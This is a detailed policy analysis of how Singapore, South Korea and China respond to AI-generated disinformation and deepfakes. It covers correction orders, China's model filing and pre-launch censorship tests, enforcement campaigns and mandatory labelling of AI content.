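In July 2026, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported that about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia had drawn more than 3 million views. According to The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026), which covers the same investigation, a network of 30 accounts had posted over 550 videos since October 2025. Close to 90% of them contained false or misleading claims, which is consistent with CNA's figure. AI had generated 98% of the presenters, mostly polished young women reading what sounded like news.

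Most of Singapore's powers don't fit these videos. The presenters aren't real people, so usually nobody could report the videos to the OSC, even once its deepfake category opens. The election ban protects only candidates. The Broadcasting Act amendments cover much worse material, and the Online Criminal Harms Act applies only to content linked to a listed offence, such as a scam or an attack on racial harmony. Some of the videos may be linked to one, but a false story about the economy probably isn't.

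POFMA fits best because it applies to false statements about public matters whoever makes them, including an invented newsreader. But a minister would have to identify a false statement of fact in each video and show that a correction served the public interest. This would be slow because the scripts often mix true and false claims. The videos average about 6,000 views each, and many would have reached most of their audience before officials finished checking them.

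A little-known part of POFMA would be more practical. It lets a minister order a platform to restrict an account that misleads people about who controls it, if someone has used the account to spread falsehoods against the public interest. Officials would then deal with 30 accounts instead of 500 videos. But they would need evidence that the accounts pretended to belong to the women on screen, since using an AI presenter is not deceptive in itself. The network could also open new accounts almost as fast as it lost old ones.

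A fake of a real person can create the same difficulty. Later that month, CNA found about 260 YouTube videos, with over a million views, in which a fake Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, mixed praise for Singapore with falsehoods about it (CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026)). Ma is an identifiable victim, but he could use the OSC only if he had a recognised connection to Singapore, and only once the deepfake category opened. The main harm is to viewers, who can't file a report on his behalf without his written consent.

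Platforms can also act without an order. TikTok removed AI-generated images of Singaporeans missing in floods in Nepal because the images broke its own rules on misinformation (Sun, 2026, *TikTok removes AI images of Singaporeans missing in Nepal floods*). Voluntary removal is faster than a ministerial order when the company agrees that the content is harmful, but Cheng's experience shows that it helps little when the company disagrees.

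Singapore's government also acts against foreign content that isn't synthetic. In 2026 it blocked 14 posts, mostly in Chinese, which used selected footage of crowded streets and a religious festival to claim that Indians were overrunning Singapore. *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space* (Hamzah, 2026) reports that the posts probably came from a platform based in China, though investigators had no evidence of a coordinated campaign by a government or organisation. A member of Parliament asked whether the current laws were too reactive. Goh Pei Ming, a junior home affairs minister, replied that the authorities had several options, including "going upstream", and that a discerning public was the most important defence.

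### South Korea's limited reach abroad

Many of the services that spread Korean deepfakes operate from other countries. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for user data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58%, according to Jung. Even a response may not identify anyone, because a company can reply that it holds no useful data.

Kim Byung-joon, who leads a team at the KCSC, South Korea's content regulator, told the August 2026 Amnesty forum that overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests and that the KCSC has no practical way to compel them. The KCSC asks Korean internet providers to block the content instead. Blocking stops casual viewers in South Korea, but the original stays online, and people can still reach or repost it through foreign servers.

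South Korean police want to station liaison officers in the countries where major platforms are based. They also want South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police in different countries preserve and exchange electronic evidence. The Council of Europe invited the country to join in 2023, but it has not done so. Membership could help investigators identify suspects before companies delete their records. It would be less help to victims who want a video removed, and no help where the host country has not joined.

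Singapore's 90% figure is hard to compare with Kim's remarks, which were about overseas sites that host illegal material, including some that exist to distribute it. The Singapore figure comes mainly from doxxing and harassment cases, and probably mostly from large platforms that do business there, so it doesn't show that Singapore is better at getting platforms to cooperate. A fair comparison would look at how often the same pornographic websites obey each country's regulator.

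The bill behind Singapore's 2025 Act lets the commissioner give orders to anyone in the world, but foreign websites may not obey. When one refuses, Singapore, like South Korea, can have domestic internet providers block it. People can get around the block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Singapore's main advantage is that many large technology companies have regional offices there, which puts staff and money within reach of its courts. South Korea's experience with Telegram suggests that pressure can work without a local office, since the company began to share information after police opened an inquiry into it.

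### Should ministers decide what is false?

Critics of POFMA argue that it lets ministers rule on claims about their own work and use the law against opponents. The first four cases, in November and December 2019, gave them good reason to worry. Those cases involved Brad Bowyer, a member of the opposition Progress Singapore Party; the States Times Review, a website run by a government critic; the Singapore Democratic Party; and Lim Tean, who led another opposition party. S. Iswaran, then the communications minister, told Parliament that the pattern was a coincidence.

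The government soon used POFMA against other targets. In January 2020, for example, it required a correction to an anonymous HardwareZone post that falsely claimed a man in Singapore had died of the new coronavirus. But it has continued to use the law when ministers have a personal stake. In December 2024, it ordered Bloomberg to add a correction notice to an article on sales of expensive houses that mentioned property deals by two ministers. Bloomberg posted the notice but stood by its reporting.

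Ministers reply that a correction leaves the original post up, so readers can compare the two versions and decide for themselves. They add that the law covers statements of fact, not opinions, and that anyone who receives an order can challenge it in court after asking the minister to cancel it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside part of an order against the Singapore Democratic Party but upheld the rest.

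The first point is a good one, because requiring a correction does much less damage to public debate than removing the post, especially when the minister turns out to be wrong. The other two are weaker. Many political claims combine fact and opinion, such as a statement that a policy has made housing unaffordable, and the minister makes the initial decision about which parts are factual. A small website must carry a notice that its article is false while it pays for a court case, and the Court of Appeal has put the burden of proof on the person challenging the order.

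The number of orders issued to opponents can't settle the dispute, because opposition politicians talk about government policy all the time and even an impartial fact-checker might correct them often. A better test would be whether ministers ever correct false claims that help the government, or act against their own supporters. The power is one-sided however carefully ministers use it, because an opposition party can't order a correction when a minister makes a false claim.

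The 2025 Act reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The OSC can act only after someone reports a harm, and the bill bars government agencies from reporting as victims. For false statements about a person, the commissioner can usually order only that the victim's reply appear with the post. But the bill requires the commissioner to follow directions from the minister in charge. During the debate, members of Parliament raised the risk of overreach, and Rahayu Mahzam, a junior minister, asked them to give the OSC "time and space" to develop its new functions (Mahzam, in *Second reading Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam*).

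An early case shows how protecting a private person can involve politics. CNA's *Online Safety Commission acts against TikTok post linking woman to Faishal's resignation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the OSC acted against a TikTok post linking a woman to the resignation of the politician Faishal Ibrahim. She may well have needed protection from strangers online, but the public also has an interest in why a politician resigns. An official who takes directions from a minister is poorly placed to weigh the two interests. An independent commissioner, or a judge who reviewed such orders within a day or two, could protect victims almost as quickly and would be easier for the government's critics to trust.

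## Registration and security review of AI services

Singapore's orders and South Korea's blocking requests deal with content that is already online. China also reviews the services that produce the content. Companies that offer chatbots, image generators or face-swap apps to the Chinese public usually have to register them with the CAC, China's lead internet regulator. For many products, companies must also convince officials before launch that the software avoids forbidden answers.

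### Who owes what under the deep synthesis provisions

China's deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, give duties to four groups. Service providers offer a tool to the public, technical supporters supply the model or software behind it, app stores distribute it, and users make things with it. A company can belong to more than one group. Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for products it sells to businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

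The table follows the official Chinese text.

| Who | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Service providers | Verify users' identities, check prompts and output, correct false information, handle complaints, protect training data, label output, assess security, file the algorithm | 7–12, 14–17, 19, 20 |
| Technical supporters | Protect training data, review their algorithms regularly, assess the security of sensitive tools, file the algorithm | 14, 15, 19 |
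| App stores | Check an app's security assessment and filing, and reject, suspend or remove apps that break the rules | 13 |
| Users | Do not make illegal content or fake news, and do not remove labels | 6, 18 |

Under Article 9, a start-up that launches a voice-cloning app must verify each user through a mobile number, an identity card number, an organisation's registration code or the state's online identity service. It can't let unverified users publish anything. Under Article 10, it must check both the script a user types and the resulting audio, using software or human reviewers. If it finds illegal or "undesirable" material, it must keep a record, report it to the authorities and act against the user, for example by closing the account.

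These duties could help with crimes that South Korean police struggle to solve. A provider could refuse to generate a nude of a user's colleague, and police would know from its records who had asked for it. But the same records would also identify someone who asked for a cartoon mocking an official.

Under Article 14, a company that lets users edit faces or voices must remind them to tell the person concerned and get that person's "separate consent", meaning consent to this particular use. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* states that technical supporters must obtain the consent themselves, but the official text requires only the reminder. A reminder is weak protection, because a man who wants a sexual fake of his colleague can click past it. A company could make users prove consent, for example by having the speaker read out a random sentence, but the provisions don't require this.

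Article 15 requires a security assessment for tools that generate or edit faces, voices and other biometric information, and for tools that depict objects or scenes that may affect national security, the nation's image or the public interest. The company can do the assessment itself or hire a specialist. Article 20 adds an assessment for any new product or function that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The same test determines who must file under Article 19. The law firm Han Kun applies that test to technical supporters too, so on its reading a supplier whose model has no such influence would not have to file.

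App stores do much to enforce these rules, since stores run by phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi can keep an unfiled app off many phones. Websites don't need an app store, so the authorities have to find unfiled ones themselves.

The provisions set no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws. But if officials find a serious security risk, Article 21 lets them order a provider to stop registering new users or suspend other services. For a young company that depends on growth, such an order may be a bigger threat than a fine.

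### How officials, companies and journalists shaped the rules

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) concludes that party leaders set the general direction of China's AI rules, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies supplied most of the content. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, worked backwards from the finished rules to find where each term and requirement came from. His conclusion contradicts foreign observers' frequent assumption that Xi Jinping dictates Chinese AI policy.

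China's first rules on algorithms, which cover recommendation systems, grew out of a dispute over news. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief because its algorithm matched readers with what interested them. Until then, the Communist Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story. The party's newspaper attacked the app, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads for three weeks.

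Deepfakes came to Chinese regulators' attention through entertainment. In February 2019, a user called "Face Change Bro" swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. Two months later, a legislative committee proposed a ban on faking a person's likeness. That August, the face-swap app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. The CAC issued its first deepfake rules in November.

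The technology company Tencent, which had plans for AI-generated media, tried to influence the regulation that followed. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the new term and a scope that covered much more than face swaps. By listing many harmless uses to improve the technology's reputation, Tencent may have helped bring those uses under regulation. Sheehan leaves this open, since officials may have planned broad rules anyway.

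Some additions had little to do with controlling information. In September 2020 a magazine article described couriers running red lights to meet delivery times set by algorithms. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that public outcry over the article led to Article 20 of those rules, which requires platforms to protect such workers' pay and rest. During the same period, police often detained couriers who led strikes.

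Sheehan's account depends partly on interviews with participants, and most of the drafting happened in private. Still, the account explains features of the rules that a purely top-down one can't, such as why a regulation about online news protects couriers.

### How filing became a test before launch

The recommendation rules took effect in March 2022 and created the algorithm registry. Under Article 24, a provider whose algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of starting the service, so it can launch before filing.

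China already had registers of this kind for websites and blockchain services. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had proposed one for algorithms in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. One expert the CAC consulted also pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. The public entries in the two registers look similar, but New York's covers algorithms used by city agencies, while China's covers algorithms used by companies.

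The deep synthesis provisions extended filing to generative software, and the CAC published the first batch of those filings in June 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* (2023). By then, officials had decided because of ChatGPT that they needed more rules. In April 2023, the CAC proposed that developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no company that trains on millions of websites could guarantee.

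According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), academics publicly suggested softer wording for this draft, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. At the time, the economy was weak, and China's leaders wanted its companies to catch up with their American rivals. The final version, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect on 15 August 2023. It asks developers to take effective steps to improve their data, a much easier standard to meet than the draft's, but it kept the rule that output must reflect "core socialist values".

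Article 17 of the Interim Measures mostly repeats the existing duties to file and to assess security, but in practice officials began to withhold acceptance of a filing until the model satisfied them. Chinese lawyers call the new arrangement "dual filing". A company first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If it offers a generative AI service to the public, it usually also has to file the model, which officials test before launch.

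Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese technology law, has written that many AI companies now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan thinks regulators treat filing more like a licence. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, and their accounts support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. Officials tested models repeatedly and sent them back for adjustment until the answers were acceptable. One lawyer said a company can't really "fail", because it can always change the model and try again. But the company still can't launch until officials are satisfied, so in practice it needs their permission.

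Zhang's description fits simpler products better. An app that connects to a model someone else has already filed can go through a lighter registration with the local CAC office. The rules also change often, and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed disagreed on some points, including whether provincial offices run the tests or just forward the documents to Beijing.

### What developers submit

Companies give the CAC much more information in the basic algorithm filing than the public sees. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies had to name their training datasets and their sources, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They did not have to submit their code. The public entries are much vaguer. The social network Weibo,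 for example, explained its list of popular searches as the sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient".

For the generative AI filing, a company submits:

- a security self-assessment report
- its service agreement with users
- its rules for labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that the self-assessment runs to more than 100 pages and that the keyword list must contain at least 10,000 terms covering 31 categories of risk, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. The company also gives the provincial regulator test accounts so that officials can question the model themselves.

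Small companies can pay someone to do the paperwork. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up and contacted sellers on the shopping site Taobao, who quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a generative AI filing. One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days, estimated about four months for the CAC's review and offered a full refund if the filing failed.

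Reviews typically take two to five months for newly developed models and two to three months for services that use an existing one, according to Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*. This delay may matter little to a large company, but a start-up could run out of money or find its product outdated before it can launch.

### What reviewers test

Reviewers mainly test whether a model gives forbidden answers. Developers have to show, for example, that their chatbot won't call Taiwan an independent country or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report that the tests use 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The tests check whether the model answers acceptably, refuses the questions it should, and avoids refusing too many ordinary ones.

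A draft technical standard from October 2023 required every training dataset to contain less than 4% objectionable content and over 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable. It also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse. Without that limit, a developer could pass by making the model refuse to discuss politics at all.

Under the 90% threshold, a model could give almost 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 sensitive questions and still pass. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials might tolerate some mistakes because a chatbot's unacceptable answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. This reasoning doesn't apply to every kind of harm, since a single user who got working instructions for a weapon could hurt many people.

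Developers' paperwork must also cover non-political subjects, including risk management, data protection, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. But it is unclear how closely anyone checks these parts. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern, and ChinaTalk found that regulators rarely emphasise biological or chemical weapons or the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

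The registry also has gaps. Qian notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models both come under a single "DeepSeek" entry, because few developers file again when they update a model. Officials stay in contact with companies after launch, so they may review some updates informally. Companies don't have to register systems they use internally, military research or services offered only abroad, so a developer could build a very powerful model and use it for its own research without filing it.

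The CAC may soon review fewer products in detail. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify filing and improve how the system grades risk. More recently, regulators have drafted a standard that sorts AI applications by risk, and China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* suggests it could lead to heavier filing duties for applications in the more serious grades. Whether this improves safety depends on what counts as serious, because a political chatbot and a model that can find software flaws might rank very differently depending on whether the test focuses on content or capability.

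### How many services have filed

At the end of 2025, the official count was 748 generative AI services, plus 435 applications that use filed models, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Singer and Sheehan and from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

| End of year | Generative AI services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
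|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | Not available |
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |

Some articles give a much higher number, over 6,000. Qian's dataset of that size also includes filings for deep synthesis algorithms. Its entries are filings, not "6,000+ approved companies" as ChinaTalk describes them, and one company can make many: Alibaba alone made 67.

The rapid growth in filings partly reflects local subsidies. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million (about $715,000) in 2025, and dozens of cities offer one-time payments. Local governments also use the number of filings as publicity. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's 200-plus filed models, 30% of the national total, as an economic achievement. A company might therefore file a product that few people will ever use.

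The CAC publishes only successful filings, so the number of models the process has kept off the market is unknown. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country and found that about 45% had filed successfully. The rest had not necessarily been rejected, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

### The campaigns against AI misuse

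The CAC backs up these rules with enforcement campaigns called "Qinglang", or "clean and bright". The 2026 campaign against AI misuse began in April. Its first phase targeted companies that had not filed their models, along with weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning", in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data an AI system uses. The second phase focused on uses of AI such as spreading false information, impersonating others and harming children.

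The figures come from Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* for the first phase and Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) for the second. All are minimums.

| | First phase, April to early July 2026 | Second phase, to 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful items removed | 6 million | 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | 26,000 | 49,000 |
| Services penalised | 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents | 2,400, including websites and apps |
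| AI goods withdrawn from sale | 1,300 | Not given |

The fall from 14,000 to 2,400 doesn't mean that companies had started to comply. The first figure includes AI agents, which are often small chatbots that users build on a larger platform, and it is unclear whether the second does too. The second phase also focused more on accounts and content.

The 14,000 products are almost 12 times as many as the 1,183 services and applications that had filed or registered by the end of 2025. Many AI products may therefore be operating without filing or registering. But an agent on a filed platform may not need its own filing, and some of the 14,000 had probably filed but broken other rules. The CAC could settle this by publishing how many lacked a required filing.

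The second phase covered a very wide range of content, including fake footage of disasters, face swaps of public figures in kissing scenes, violent cartoons aimed at children, and AI agents with pornographic profile pictures. The CAC also acted against accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with absurd plots. The total therefore combines items that can cause panic, such as a faked disaster, with items that mostly offend taste, such as a silly version of a novel.

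The 2025 campaign was much smaller, removing 960,000 items in two months, or about 480,000 a month, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. The first phase in 2026 removed about 2 million a month and the second nearly 3 million. The totals alone don't show whether AI misuse grew that fast, platforms improved their detection software, or officials counted more kinds of content.

They also can't show how much harmful material the campaigns missed. People in China upload over 130 million videos a day, or about 7.5 billion over the 58 days between the two announcements in 2026. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 5.61 million items removed in the second phase were new videos. That same official count would mean the campaign caught about 75% of the videos that broke the rules if one in 1,000 did, but about 1.5% if one in 20 did.

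Outsiders have no good way to check the numbers. The CAC reports on its own campaign, and platforms that want to avoid punishment remove much of the content. In its announcements, the CAC hides part of each account name, so researchers can't look up what the person posted. It also leaves out how many lawful posts platforms removed by mistake or restored after a complaint.

The campaigns may still deter people. A company that hasn't filed its chatbot now has reason to fear having it taken down, and Chambers warns that services with many users or illegal content are especially at risk. As with Singapore's election ban, sampling public posts before, during and after a campaign would show whether violations became rarer and stayed rare.

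### Expertise or political control

The best argument for filing is that officials learn about a technology they will have to regulate for decades. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding", because each new law can reuse it to require different information. When CAC officials first met ByteDance staff to discuss the company's algorithms, they understood so little that the staff had to explain them with metaphors. Less than two years later, regulators were testing chatbots before launch and had numerical standards for judging them. A government that waits for a perfect law before talking to developers misses this chance to learn.

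The counterargument is that officials have mostly learned to censor. Sheehan himself says information control was the overriding goal of the early AI rules, and the audits concentrate on politically sensitive answers. He and Du describe the party as the final judge of what "security" means. The rules give people some protection from companies, such as the right to turn off personalised recommendations, but none from the state. A registry that helps officials check a chatbot's safety also helps them control what it tells people about their government.

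The two views are compatible, because censoring a chatbot requires skill in testing it. Testers have to try indirect questions, misspellings and role-play to find out whether it will discuss Tiananmen. They could use similar methods to find out whether it will help someone make a poison, but they would also need to know enough chemistry to judge whether the answer was dangerous. A political censor can recognise a forbidden opinion much more easily than a false or missing step in a laboratory procedure.

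It is also unclear who has gained the expertise. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC outsources tests to other organisations. If so, contractors may hold much of the knowledge, although the government could still call on them. Agents who write companies' filings to a formula may know how to pass the review without telling officials much about the model. Officials would learn little, for example, from a 100-page report that a Taobao seller had mostly written for a different client.

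On the available evidence, political control explains more of what reviewers do today, though the power to delay a launch could serve other purposes if the government changed the tests. The CAC could help to settle whether filing builds general expertise by publishing anonymised reasons for sending filings back. The claim would be much stronger if reviewers often found privacy leaks or security flaws, but hard to defend if they nearly always found forbidden speech.

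## Labels on AI-generated content

Chinese AI services that have filed with the authorities must also label what they generate. The deep synthesis provisions already required labels in 2023 but left companies to design them. The Labelling Measures, which the CAC and three other agencies issued in March 2025, set out who must add, check and keep the labels. A mandatory national standard, *GB 45438-2025*, fixes their size, position and format. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. South Korea has had a much lighter labelling duty since January 2026.

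### What a label must contain

An explicit label is a mark that people can see or hear. Companies must add one when their service could confuse or mislead the public. The standard lists many typical cases, including chatbots, voice cloning, face swaps, image generators and music generators. The requirements below follow the Chinese text and the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

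| Medium | Minimum explicit label |
|---|---|
| Text | The words "AI" and "generated" or "synthesised", or a small "AI" mark, at the start, end or middle |
| Image | The same words at an edge or corner, with letters at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short), at the start, end or middle |
| Video | Words at an edge or corner of the opening frame, at least 5% as tall as the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
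| Virtual scene | Words of the same size at an edge or corner of the opening view |
| Chat window or similar interface | A notice that stays visible near the content or elsewhere on the screen |

On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the label's letters must be at least 54 pixels tall, which is easy to read. But the label only has to appear for two seconds, so anyone can remove it by trimming the start of the clip. The Measures also require a notice around the video player, but that notice is part of the app and isn't saved in the video file.

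An implicit label is a mark in the file's data that machines can read. It goes in the metadata, the descriptive information that a file carries alongside its picture or sound. As *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains, this duty applies even when nobody could mistake the content for real. The metadata must hold:

- whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated
- the name or code of the company that generated it
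- that company's unique number for the item
- the name or code of the platform that distributes it
- the platform's unique number for the item

Separate official guidance explains where to write these fields in JPEG, PNG and other image files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic image content*. The standard also reserves space for an optional digital signature or similar security check, which could show whether someone has tampered with the label. Without such a check, a forger could write an AI label into a genuine video to discredit it, and a platform might repeat the false label to viewers.

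The CAC encourages digital watermarks but doesn't require them. A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive some changes that erase metadata. In an official Q&A, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the agency explained that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden labels in text remain technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

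That leaves little to keep a label on AI-generated text once someone copies it. In March 2025 a man surnamed Xu used an app's AI writing feature to invent a story that a celebrity had gambled away his fortune, and spread it across several platforms. Police detained him for eight days. Under the new rules, the app would have to add a visible notice to such a story, but Xu could leave it out when pasting the text elsewhere.

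### One video from generator to feed

In August 2025, a month before China's labelling rules took effect, Wang Hao posted a short AI-generated video celebrating his "new Maybach", with no on-screen disclosure that AI had made it. Wang, who runs a bed and breakfast in Lanzhou, actually drives a van worth less than a tenth as much. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that "old friends" phoned to ask for loans.

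Suppose Wang had made the video a month later with Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Doubao would have had to put the visible label on the opening frame and write its name and an item number into the metadata. It would have set the field for AI content to 1, which means the content is definitely AI-generated. When Wang uploaded the file to the short-video app Douyin, Douyin would have had to read the metadata, place a clear notice beside the video and add its own name and item number to the file.

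If Wang instead uploaded a screen recording, the metadata would be missing, and Douyin would have to rely on what he declared or what it could detect. Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, calls AI-generated content "confirmed" when the metadata identifies it, "possible" when the user declares it and "suspected" when the platform detects it.

| Category | What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Metadata value |
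|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| Possible | No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Suspected | No such metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other signs of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

A platform that finds none of these shows the video without an AI label. An honest user's video gets a weaker notice than it would if the file were intact, because the platform has only the user's word, and a dishonest user's video gets no notice if it avoids detection.

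Since May 2026, the CAC has required people who post short videos to choose one of six options before publishing: fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, a repost, personal opinion, or "no label needed". The last is meant for genuine footage of everyday life and doesn't appear on the video. The requirement should help with people who forget to declare AI content. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can still choose "no label needed", but would be making a false declaration.

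### Unlabelled files and the ban on removal

Article 9 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA's English text, 2025) lets a company provide a file without the explicit label if the user asks for one. A designer might ask for this to keep "AI-generated" off a picture meant for a poster. The company must first set out the user's labelling duties in its user agreement, and must keep records of who received the file for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file. Before publishing the picture, the user must declare that it is AI-generated and add a visible label.

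Six months may be too short for some victims. If a woman discovers a fake of herself a year after someone made it, the generator may already have deleted the record that would identify the user.

Some companies use the exception to offer unmarked output as a product feature. Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video generator, watermarks free users' output but not paying subscribers'. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, directs users to an unmarked option that explains the legal requirements. The overseas version of ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 has no visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

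Article 10 prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or providing tools for others to do so. The Measures don't define "maliciously", so it is unclear whether the ban covers someone who cuts off a label while cropping a picture to fit a page. The Measures leave penalties to other laws.

### South Korea's lighter duty

Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act makes AI businesses responsible for labelling, as *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*, a Chinese expert commentary in Huanqiu, also notes. A business must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and it must label what the product generates. If the generated sound, images or video would be hard to tell from reality, the notice must be clear enough for users to recognise.

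The rules exempt products whose use of AI is obvious, for example from the name, and tools that a business uses only for its own internal work. For artistic and creative works, a business can place the notice where it doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. For content other than realistic fakes, a business can use a machine-readable mark if it also informs the user at least once.

The Korean Act omits much of what China's labelling rules require. It doesn't require ordinary users to declare AI content when they post it, or platforms that merely host a video to look for hidden labels. Someone who generates a deepfake with a compliant tool, crops out the visible label and posts the result may commit another offence, but doesn't breach the Act's labelling duty.

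The penalties are also light. A business that fails to give the advance notice risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,600). If a business left the label off the output, the authorities would first order it to correct the problem and could fine it if it refused. Before the Act took effect in January 2026, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the duty was not enforced with fines in late 2026.

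### The February 2026 action and what followed

On 12 February 2026, the CAC announced a crackdown on unlabelled AI content, with 13,421 accounts penalised and more than 543,000 items removed, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). That is about 40 items per account, though platforms may also have removed items from accounts they didn't penalise. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls it the first major enforcement action that the authorities had disclosed since the labelling requirement began.

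The law firm Merits & Tree summarises the CAC's notice, which described five groups of cases:

- invented animal stories, such as a dog that rescues a baby at a railway station
- face swaps and cloned voices of public figures, including New Year greetings that sellers had made without permission
- fake pictures and videos of fires
- violent or disturbing versions of children's cartoons, such as a pregnant Ultraman
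- tutorials, software and services for removing AI labels

In April, the CAC punished three platforms for labelling failures, with measures including regulatory inquiries, correction orders and warnings. It also penalised the individuals responsible (Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026)). These measures are mild for a large company, but the personal penalties may get managers' attention.

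The CAC's later figures for short videos cover staged videos as well as AI-generated ones, so they do not measure AI labelling alone. On 12 May, Yicai Global (2026) reported that the agency had taken down more than 520,000 short videos since January and penalised over 68,000 accounts. In the first two months of the six-option rule, platforms removed another 241,000 videos, penalised 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, according to Science and Technology Daily's *短视频内容标注不规范？中央网信办从严处置* (2026).

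Platforms therefore fixed about five labels for every video they removed. That seems sensible when the missing label is the only problem. Many of the published cases involved people acting, such as a supposed single father delivering food with his child. Such a video can be as deceptive as an AI fake, and the "fictional" option covers it without anyone having to work out which software the maker used.

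### How much AI content carries a label

Xinhua reports that in the four months after the rules took effect, the main Chinese generators labelled more than 150 billion items and leading social media platforms put notices on more than 220 million. The second figure is about 0.15% of the first, but this isn't a detection rate, because the first figure includes text, and most chatbot answers are probably never posted on social media.

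The figures show that companies have built labelling systems that operate at a very large scale. Judging how well those systems work also requires knowing how many AI-generated items people posted. Even if all 220 million notices had been on videos, they would have covered only about 1.4% of the almost 16 billion videos that people in China upload in four months. That would be excellent coverage if 1.5% of the videos were AI-generated, but poor coverage if 15% were.

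Independent checks have been small. In June 2026, reporters from the state broadcaster tried to post videos on the 12 platforms that had piloted the six-option rule. Ten made them choose a label, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let them publish with one click (CCTV News' *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026)). The reporters did not test whether the platforms caught people who chose the wrong label.

Other evidence comes from people who looked at their own feeds. A ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on the social network RedNote in February 2026, and *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* still found clear examples there and on WeChat in early June. These observations show that labels are often missing, but not what percentage of AI content lacks them, because neither set was a random sample. They also miss the most convincing fakes, which an observer would take for real.

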